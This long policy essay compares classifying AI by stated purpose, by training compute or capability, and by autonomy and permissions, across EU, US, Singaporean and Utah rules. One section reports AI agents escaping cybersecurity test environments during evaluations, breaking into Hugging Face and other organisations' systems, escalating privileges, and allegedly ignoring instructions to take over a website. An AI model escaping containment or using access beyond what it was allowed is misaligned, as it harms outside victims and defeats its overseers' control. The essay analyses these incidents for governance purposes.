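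The European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing health data, is a precedent of sorts. Ruschemeier explains in the heise online interview that it permits use of the data for broad purposes such as education and health research, and prohibits use for credit and insurance contracts or advertising. Ruschemeier considers this a very rudimentary version of what is needed.

The pair would count basic research as a permitted purpose, in reply to the worry that researchers cannot know in advance what they will find. Researchers could explore freely, but anyone who wanted to apply the resulting model in practice would need a review of the new purpose.

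A list would settle who chooses the purposes, but its entries could be as vague as the ones the 2013 Opinion criticised. If "office work" is on the list, it might cover comparing thirty CVs in a table. A list precise enough to exclude that will also exclude many harmless uses that nobody thought to include. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier understandably leave the detailed list to later work, but much of the difficulty is in writing it.

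The training data raises a more basic problem, because people write web pages to sell bicycles, argue about football or remember the dead, and hardly any write them to train a language model. Read literally, the first of the two rules would forbid most language models before anyone consulted a list. A legislature could make an exception for public text, but the model's purpose would then depend on the legislature's choice rather than on the promise made to the people who supplied the data. The proposal is so persuasive in the hospital example because of that promise.

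The scholars might accept this outcome. In 2024 they wrote that the social benefit of AI models was still speculative in most areas, while the harms were proven. The claim that the benefit is speculative is much harder to defend now, and a ban on open-ended models would sacrifice more of that benefit. The proposal remains attractive for narrower models trained on sensitive data, where the original purpose is clear and the people concerned had good reason to rely on it.

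### What data protection authorities say about general systems and agents

The authorities have mostly tried to stretch the existing rule to fit general-purpose AI. France's authority, the CNIL, said in February 2025 that a developer who cannot define every future use at the training stage may instead describe the type of system and its main potential functions. This lets a general-purpose model satisfy the rule, but it also changes what counts as a purpose, because a list of functions describes what the model can do, not why anyone will use it.

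The ICO has been less flexible. In December 2024 it kept the position it had consulted on, that developing a model and building an application on it are different purposes, and that an organisation must define each specifically enough. A company therefore could not justify processing its customers' data by citing the broad aims of the firm that trained the model.

The ICO turned to agents in January 2026, in a report on future technology that it did not present as formal guidance. The warning that Osmond and Jego responded to came from this report. The ICO was concerned that organisations would define purposes very broadly to make room for open-ended tasks, and that agents would process more personal information than a task needed. It also stressed that organisations remain responsible for how the agents they use handle personal data, so the restaurant owner would be responsible for an agent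 that scored the waiters unprompted.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, as Nannini and colleagues report, describes agentic AI as systems that fulfil goals rather than isolated tasks. This makes purpose limitation difficult to apply, because a goal can be clear without specifying why particular data will be used. For example, waiters cannot tell from the goal "keep costs down" what will happen to their sick notes. To comply, the business owner would have to assign a purpose to each data source the agent can access and find a way to make the agent respect it.

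### The proposed GDPR amendments

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal went through a separate procedure from the 2026 amendment to the AI Act. The Commission's draft would keep the basic rule in Article 5(1)(b) and the five-factor test. It would not add a separate purpose rule for agents or trained models.

Several of the changes would nonetheless make reuse easier. Reuse for research or statistics would count as compatible without the Article 6(4) test, and the definition of scientific research would expressly allow for commercial interests. An AI developer might argue that training a new model qualifies as scientific research. Another provision would confirm that companies may rely on their "legitimate interests" as a legal basis for developing and operating AI, subject to safeguards, but it would not settle whether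 a new use of the data is compatible with the old one.

The proposed definition of personal data matters more for Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's argument. Information would not count as personal for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could. More datasets would then fall outside the GDPR when they changed hands, so purpose limitation would no longer apply to the recipient. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Article 29 Working Party, joined the European Data Protection Supervisor in urging lawmakers to reject that change.

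## The case for classifying by capability

Purpose limitation and the AI Act's high-risk tier both depend on a stated purpose. Capability-based classification instead sets a developer's duties by what a model can do, or by a proxy such as the amount of computation used to train it, regardless of the product's stated purpose.

The main argument for classifying by capability is that developers can test what a model can do before they know how it will be used. A general-purpose model can write software, explain laboratory methods and compare CVs before its developer has sold it to anyone. The developer cannot list every use customers will find, but it can test how far the model gets in breaking into a simulated company network. Boine and Rolnick objected that the high-risk rules make providers meet requirements for a use they have not identified. A test of hacking ability does not depend on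 identifying a use, and its result stays the same when a restaurant owner switches from using the model for menus to using it for CVs.

Classifying by capability works best for abilities that are rare and dangerous in themselves. If a model could guide a novice through making a deadly virus, it would hardly matter that its maker sold it as a homework helper. But almost every language model can compare two documents, nearly always harmlessly, and that ability is enough to rank job applicants. A law that imposed duties on any model able to rank applicants would therefore cover nearly the whole market.

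### How the AI Act picks out the most capable models

The AI Act classifies general-purpose models in two steps. The European Commission alone enforces this part of the Act, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it applies these steps.

The first step is to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission thought it impractical to list the tasks such a model must be able to do, so it uses an indicative test. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a speech-to-text model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets both criteria, but it is not general-purpose if all it can do well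 is transcribe speech.

The second step is to decide whether a general-purpose model has systemic risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page lists two ways a model can qualify. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The second is designation by the Commission, which can designate a model it considers equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

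Annex XIII, as reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what the Commission must consider before designating a model. The criteria include the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), the training data, the computation, the kinds of input and output, and the model's autonomy, access to tools and reach. The annex presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

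One advantage of compute over any direct test of ability is that a company can know it before the model exists. Developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* page.

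A provider can contest the presumption with evidence, such as benchmark scores, that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not by pointing to its safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses the risk, though the safeguards help the provider meet its duties.

This is the opposite of the Commission's approach to purpose. The maker of Scribe, the imaginary assistant whose documents all exclude hiring, keeps it out of the high-risk tier by how it describes the product, but no wording in the manual would take the model inside Scribe out of the systemic-risk class.

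Providers of models in that class must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion. These duties took effect in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

### Working out the compute

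For large language models of the usual design, the European Commission offers an approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments a model learns from). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the model to correct its parameters takes about four more.

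For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below the 10^25 line. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, it is:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the threshold. Meta released models of about these sizes in 2024. The smaller model would cross the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

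A company can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The Commission's example uses an Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error.

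Neither method accounts for tools. If a company connects the 70-billion-parameter model to a web browser, a code editor and the staff inbox, the model's training compute is still 6.3 × 10^24, and the larger model's would likewise stay at 3.8 × 10^25. Training a model to use tools counts because it changes the parameters, but attaching a tool to a finished model requires no training. The methods also leave out the time a model spends reasoning when someone uses it, although longer reasoning often produces better answers.

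Under a separate Commission rule, summarised in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train it on another 5.2 trillion tokens. A recruitment firm that trained the model on five million CVs of a thousand tokens each would use about a thousandth of that compute. The firm could still become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, because it would have given the model a listed use.

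### What the Code of Practice requires

Compute determines which companies must test their models, but not what they should test for. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides much of that guidance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined. The Code is voluntary, and according to the European Parliament's research briefing, following it does not create the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested such a standard for general-purpose models.

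The Code's chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories must always assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, such as helping someone to build a weapon
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in other people's systems
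- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

The Code's rules on evaluation partly correct the formula's omission of tools. A model that fails to break into a server when an evaluator asks it one question may succeed with a command line, a place to record its plans and a hundred attempts. Signatories must therefore test a model with the kind of tools and supporting software that a capable misuser could assemble. The tests should also reflect the products in which the company expects the model to operate.

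Signatories then define risk tiers for each of the four risks, mainly in terms of capability. A company might set its first cyber tier at finding known flaws in old software, its second at breaking into a small firm's network unaided, and its third at breaking into a well-defended bank. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model can do, so that the company decides in advance what it will treat as a more serious risk. It must also explain which tiers it considers acceptable and what safeguards it will have when a model reaches them.

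Companies write these tiers themselves, much as providers write their own statements of purpose. But a regulator can repeat a hacking test and compare the results, and it has no comparable test for what a provider intended. A greater weakness is that the Code is voluntary. This matters because Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Code requires extensive measures against people misusing agents, while the Act itself gives such misuse relatively little attention.

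### Compute, revenue and companionship in American laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses compute, but its threshold is ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer. The 405-billion-parameter model therefore exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian one. With the same 15.6 trillion tokens, it would need more than a trillion parameters to count as a frontier model in California.

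SB 53 adds a revenue test. Anyone who trains a frontier model is a frontier developer, but a developer is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous year. Large developers have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework and giving the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

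New York's RAISE Act has moved towards the same design. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also counted some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. After amendments, the law uses California's kind of trigger. According to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for most incident reports. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

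A revenue threshold is meant to spare start-ups the cost of compliance. But revenue does not indicate how dangerous a model is, so a start-up with a very capable model would escape the heavier duties.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan go further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that the main trigger for regulation should be a feature of the company, such as its spending on AI research and development, rather than of any one model or use. They reason that some of the risk comes from how a company behaves as a whole, including how it guards its models and uses them internally, and that technical thresholds for models go out of date as methods change. SB 53 is a hybrid by this standard, because a company's size matters only once it trains a frontier model.

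California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, regulates AI systems by what they can do, without mentioning compute. As enacted in October 2025, it covers an AI system with human-like responses that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts. This definition is much closer to a capability test than the European Commission's approach to high-risk systems, although BSA accused the Commission of adopting such a test.

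Use still matters under SB 243, which exempts a bot "used only for" customer service, a business's operations and certain other work, such as productivity tasks. Scribe's maker could not rely on a statement in the manual that Scribe is not a friend. If the assistant can keep up a relationship, and people use it for company as well as for drafting reports, it seems to fall within the definition. But SB 243 provides no measure of what it takes to meet someone's social needs, so a provider may find it harder to tell whether the law applies than to calculate its FLOP.

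### ESM3 and the limits of compute

Compute is easy to count, but the European Commission itself calls it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability. ESM3, a family of biology models from the start-up EvolutionaryScale, illustrates this. A researcher gives ESM3 part of a protein, such as some of its amino acids or a description of its function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to design new proteins for medicines, and the smallest version is free to download for research.

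*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) compares ESM3's abilities with a seven-step account of how someone might carry out a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. It concludes that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier, including design and weaponisation, but these are subjective judgements based on the model's documentation, with no laboratory measurements. The paper also cites researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. Even so, one would expect a law about dangerous capabilities to give authorities some way to investigate.

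The Commission's definition of a general-purpose model makes it hard to classify ESM3 as one, because the test requires a model to produce language or pictures and ESM3 produces proteins. The Commission's examples of models outside the rules also include those built for "modelling weather patterns or physical systems". Yet ESM3 performs many tasks within biology, and the Act's preamble suggests that a billion parameters and large-scale training indicate generality. The designation criteria in Annex XIII mention biological sequences, but the Commission can only designate a model that is already general-purpose.

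The compute figures probably make the gap wider than the paper suggests. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and say it saw 771 billion tokens. On those numbers, the Commission's formula gives:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The published figure more likely belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the training compute of the version anyone can download is about one-fifteenth of the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models and less than one-thousandth of the threshold for systemic risk. A threshold low enough to include that version would also include many harmless language models.

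The paper proposes that the Commission read "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3, then revise the guidelines to recognise models with many abilities in one specialised field. It also suggests amending the Act so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose. These changes would keep classification by capability but rely less on the proxy. Classification by purpose would do no better here, because protein design is a legitimate purpose that Annex III does not list.

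The 10^25 threshold also risks covering too many models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to cross it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which was based on 2023 technology, but it had not committed to doing so. The threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text of Article 51.

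Raising the threshold would keep the class small, but it could exclude models that are still as dangerous as before. The definition of high-impact capabilities has the same weakness because it compares each model with the most advanced models of its time. Suppose a model that could help make a virus in 2026 is no longer among the most advanced in 2028. Its maker might then argue that it lacks high-impact capabilities, even though it could still help make the virus.

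Distillation creates another gap. Under the guidelines, a developer need not count the compute used to train the larger parent model, although it must count the compute used to generate private training text. Training an 8-billion-parameter student model on 10 trillion tokens takes only 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, yet the student may inherit abilities that took far more compute to develop.

Companies report their own compute. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), warned that the most demanding duties depend on these self-declarations and called for the EU to build the capacity to check them. Stated purposes raise a similar problem, but compute is easier to check because a training run leaves records of chips and electricity that an inspector can examine.

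### Capability can change after the test

A direct test of ability avoids many of these problems, but the result depends on the setup the evaluator gives the model. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar game-like environments. It scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the scores, as Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) reported in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

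The gap of almost thirty points came from the software around the model, with no change in its training compute. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, and a similar change in setup might matter less for biology or hacking. But if a company's risk tier began at a score of 80%, the same model would fall into that tier with only one of the two setups.

Evaluators can respond by using the best setup they can build with current tools, as the Code requires. But they cannot test a better setup that a customer invents six months later, or the private databases and company accounts that a deployer connects. Recital 111 of the Act, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's website, acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

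The Code therefore has signatories keep assessing their models after release, and the Commission expects assessment throughout a model's life. This weakens the argument from timing. Testing before release can establish only a minimum level of ability, because someone may later find a way to make the model do more. The claim that abilities exist before anyone chooses a use is true of a model alone but only partly true of an agent, whose abilities also depend on what other people have connected to it.

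### The agents that attacked outside systems in 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data processing. The agent then gave itself greater privileges and moved through the internal network, taking tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack until OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

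The models escaped the test environment while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. Soon after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet during evaluations and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The European Commission is also looking into an earlier incident in May, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

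A stated purpose would have been almost useless for predicting these attacks. A company can truthfully sell a model for programming and office work, and hacking a stranger's servers is not among the eight areas of Annex III. The victims were not customers or job applicants and had no dealings with the models. But signatories to the Code must assess four risks, two of which are cyber offence and loss of control. The labs ran these tests because they already suspected that the models could hack.

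The incidents cast doubt on the idea that testing before release keeps the public safe. The labs were doing roughly what capability-based regulation requires, and the testing itself caused the harm. A model capable enough to need a hacking test may also be capable enough to escape the test environment. Putting the model in the right tier therefore did little good without an environment that could contain it.

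It is also unclear whether the AI Act applies. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which could exempt OpenAI's unreleased model. But in its guidelines, the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run and expects providers to manage systemic risk from then on. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were contesting the Act's scope.

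The Commission may soon have to take a position. It asked both companies for information in October and, according to Uuk, asked them in November how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations in early December. These could begin that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment even though they took place during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

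Reporting rules also have gaps. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack. California's SB 53, as enacted, makes loss of control over a frontier model reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that injured nobody would have to qualify under another heading, such as a model deceiving its developer to get round controls.

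These cases support Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument, because the harm came from what companies did inside their own laboratories, before there was a product or a customer. A duty to run tests securely would apply to the company whatever the model's legal status. But a trigger based on a company's size or spending would miss a small firm with a dangerous biology model, so ESM3 is as much a problem for entity-based regulation as for compute thresholds.

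### Why capability tiers cannot replace use tiers

Hiring is the reverse of the Hugging Face case, because a model does not need to be powerful to rank thirty applicants. One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model with a billion parameters that took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about a fifteenth of the systemic-risk threshold. A model of that size can produce a ranking. American courts used COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, long before large language models existed. The child protection worker in Victoria who put case details into ChatGPT needed fluent writing, which many modest models can produce.

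A less capable model is more likely to misread a CV or overlook a qualification, so duties that increase with capability would be lightest where these mistakes are most common. A more capable model could still be biased.

Systemic risk arguably already includes harm to fundamental rights. If thousands of employers rank applicants with the same model, and it consistently gives lower scores to people with gaps in their employment, those people may be rejected everywhere they apply. This risk is a good reason to test the most widely used models for bias before release. But to find out whether a particular employer's ranking is fair, an evaluator needs to know the job, the applicants and how the employer uses the scores. Testing in the developer's laboratory can't provide these facts about use.

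Capability tiers therefore suit harms that a model can cause whatever its maker sells it for, such as helping with a weapon or attacking outside systems, while use tiers suit harms that depend on somebody's decision about a job, a loan or a child. The AI Act is right to have both, and Dantas's view that regulators should apply them side by side holds up better against the objections than any proposal to choose one.

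Using both sets of tiers still leaves a gap. Neither covers the restaurant's cost-cutting agent if it runs on the 70-billion-parameter model and its maker has excluded employment uses. The agent can still cut the waiters' shifts, because the owner gave it access to the rota and the staff's messages.

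## The case for classifying by autonomy and permissions

If the restaurant owner revoked the cost-cutting agent's access to the rota and the staff's messages, the agent could no longer change anyone's shifts, although its model, training compute and stated purpose would stay the same. Some researchers would therefore grade agents by their permissions (which tools and data they may use and which actions they may take) and their autonomy (how much they do without a person's involvement).

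Classifying agents by autonomy and permissions is appealing partly because permissions are recorded. An inspector can find out whether an agent can send email by looking up its current access rights, but has to interpret brochures and manuals to find out what the company intended.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as a design decision separate from an agent's abilities and tools. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has more autonomy than one that has a browser and a code editor but must ask before every step, even though the second agent can do much more.

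To show the difference, they imagine an agent whose model, tools and request stay the same while only the user's role changes. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports on request, completes code | Everything, including the plan |
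| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks alongside the user | Can edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking which topics to explore | Can comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Chooses sources and data, stopping only for passwords, obstacles or sign-off | Can approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the finished report alone | Can read the log and switch the agent off |

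Feng and colleagues think level 1 suits high-stakes expert work and level 4 suits tasks with many minor decisions. They expect the risks of level 5 to outweigh the benefits in most cases.

The proposed "autonomy certificates" would turn the levels into a classification. A government agency, non-profit or company would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and evidence that it stays within that level, and the certifier would run its own tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, so the agent's classification could change with its permissions even if its advertised purpose stayed the same.

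Feng and colleagues think an agent's code is not enough to establish its autonomy level, because the code does not show how the agent and its user interact. They suggest running the agent alone on a set of tasks, then adding approvals, then advice, until it reaches a chosen success rate. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its level. This test may confuse design with skill, since a weak agent that needs advice could get the same level as a strong one built to ask for it. An agent's configuration may show its permissions at any moment, but it only partly shows how autonomous the agent is.

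### Four dimensions of agency

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, add three dimensions to autonomy and score each from 0 to 5. Three of the four scales run as follows:

| Score | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | No goal | No task |
| 1 | One automated task, the rest under direct oversight | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
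| 2 | A range of tasks, with a person ready to take over | One goal that needs a complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks |
| 3 | Most tasks, with human input on critical decisions | Several subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most human cognitive domains |
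| 5 | All tasks without oversight | Sets its own goals and interprets vague ones | Every human cognitive task |

The remaining dimension, efficacy, is how much an agent can change its surroundings. An agent that only observes scores 0. In a simulated environment, constrained impact scores 1, intermediate impact 2 and comprehensive impact 3. The same impact scores one point more if the agent works through people and two more if it acts physically. A robot with constrained impact scores 3 (1 + 2), the same as a chatbot with intermediate influence over people (2 + 1).

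Scoring autonomy and efficacy separately is useful because autonomy alone is a weak indicator of danger. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give an autonomy score of 3 both to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. But AlphaGo scores only 1 for efficacy, because it can't affect anything outside the game, while Claude scores 3. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 on both dimensions, although it is less general than Claude.

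They want oversight to match these profiles. An agent with an autonomy score of 1 might need only periodic review, while one with a score of 4 might need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. New tools can change an agent's profile even if its model stays the same, so they also favour reassessing each deployment regularly.

### One office agent, before and after

Nannini and colleagues start with an inventory rather than a score, arguing that a provider's basic compliance task is to list an agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The provider can then work out which laws apply, including data protection and cybersecurity rules as well as the AI Act.

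Suppose a manager has an office agent that handles email and appointments, and the company then lets it read personnel files so that it can prepare for staff meetings. The inventory changes like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| External actions | Sends email, books meetings and travel | The same, plus circulating notes on named employees |
| Data flows | Messages, appointments and documents | Also appraisals, pay and sick leave |
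| Connected systems | Email, calendar, travel sites | Also the personnel database |
| Affected persons | The manager and correspondents | Also everyone on the staff |

Before the change, the agent resembles the personal assistant in Nannini and colleagues' list of common agents, which has transparency duties under the AI Act and data protection duties under the GDPR. Afterwards, a single request could have it evaluate employees, a use that Annex III lists. Access to the files does not itself make the agent high-risk, because the company might use them only to find out who is on leave. But granting access gives the company a definite moment to reconsider the classification, which it lacks when an HR team gradually moves from summaries to rankings over several months.

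The change hardly affects the agent's grades. The manager approves the same steps as before, so the level of autonomy doesn't change. Reading a database counts as observation on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale, so it doesn't raise that score either. A scheme that measured only how freely an agent acts would miss that the agent can now read about the staff, which is what matters most to them.

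The inventory also shows which permissions the company could remove. Nannini and colleagues cite a draft European cybersecurity standard that gives the example of an email agent that needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government has published the fullest official guidance along these lines. It launched this guidance in Davos in January 2026, according to a release from its digital ministry, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's media and technology regulator, draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. It advises organisations but does not assign legal duties to each grade of agent.

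The framework separates an agent's "action-space", which depends mainly on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy. For example, a software agent with a small action-space and little autonomy can see a list of files but needs approval to open one. An agent with a lot of both can browse the web, write code and release it to customers on its own. IMDA's four degrees of human involvement, which draw on the Knight essay, range from approving every action to only observing.

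Organisations are then supposed to assess risk by combining impact and likelihood. Access to sensitive data, the right to change records and irreversible actions increase the impact of a failure. Greater autonomy, complex tasks and exposure to untrusted outside systems make failure more likely. But the first item under impact is the domain and use case, because a mistake in a payment matters more than one in a meeting summary. Singapore therefore assesses permissions as well as use.

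One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can grade actions instead of whole agents. Dayos, an automation firm, scored each type of IT request by the severity of a mistake, whether staff could reverse it, and whether human review was feasible. Its agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, including failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. It is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security and permissions.

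The scheme is sensible, but an action can look reversible when its effects are not. Dayos puts access requests in the automated tier because staff can reverse the agent's actions there. If a request covered personnel files, the company could withdraw the access later, but anyone who had already read the files would still know what they contained.

### Narrow the agent or govern the actor

Faroldi doubts that general agents have a purpose specific enough to assess, and offers regulators two options. The first is to restrict agents to narrow settings, where an assessor can estimate how often an agent will break set rules, or how far it will depart from what an ideally aligned agent would do.

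For the office agent, an assessor might give the deletion of a personnel file a severity of 100 and an unnecessary look at a medical note a severity of 10. If these happen in 0.1% and 2% of tasks, the expected harm per task is:

(0.001 × 100) + (0.02 × 10) = 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3

In this invented example, the snooping contributes twice as much to the sum as the deletions do. The assessor can calculate the sum without a statement of what the agent is for, but must know the setting well enough to estimate the probabilities.

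For agents too general for that, Faroldi proposes governing them more like people. The law imposes obligations and prohibitions on people rather than listing their intended purpose and foreseeable misuses, and it assumes they can understand these rules and treat them as reasons to act. Developers would have to build agents that can do the same. Faroldi considers the two paths complementary, the first for monitoring risk in bounded deployments and the second for determining which agents companies may deploy at all.

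The second path has a serious weakness. Faroldi argues that general agents resemble people partly because outsiders cannot reliably tell from behaviour whether an agent accepts a norm or merely complies. If so, a regulator could not reliably check the quality on which the approach rests. Human law copes with the same problem by punishing people and making them pay, but an agent has no money or liberty to lose. Faroldi recognises this and asks the Commission to study mandatory insurance and liability for developers.

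### Utah's list of acne treatments

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot that gives a medical AI narrow permissions. The AI, from Nolla Health, issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the AI may choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

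Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with the relevant regulator to adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its contract with Nolla, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts twelve months and covers the service "solely as outlined in the Proposal" that the company submitted. If Nolla's AI prescribed something outside that proposal, the company would lose the contract's protection for that act. Under the EU's high-risk rules, by contrast, a stated purpose mainly determines which duties apply.

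The pilot also supports Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy is a design decision. The AI's list of treatments is the same for patient 99 and patient 101, but a physician must approve the prescription in advance only for patient 99. In IMDA's terms, the physician's role changes from approving every action to observing.

A check of 100 patients may not be enough. If physicians found no serious errors among them, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If they found none among 500 patients, that limit would fall to about 0.6%. A short list of creams makes these rates easier to accept because it limits the harm a wrong choice can do, but it gives less protection to a patient whose rash is not acne and who needed a different diagnosis.

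The *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page describes Utah's earlier pilot, which automates routine prescription renewals. Although this task is narrower, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about it in April 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

### Permissions that change by the hour

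A medical pilot can keep its list of actions fixed for a year, but most offices cannot. The office agent might gain access to a personnel file at ten o'clock for one meeting and lose it at eleven, and no authority could reclassify it that often. IMDA acknowledges that agents in complex settings need permissions that change with the context, risk and task, while current authorisation systems usually have fixed scopes.

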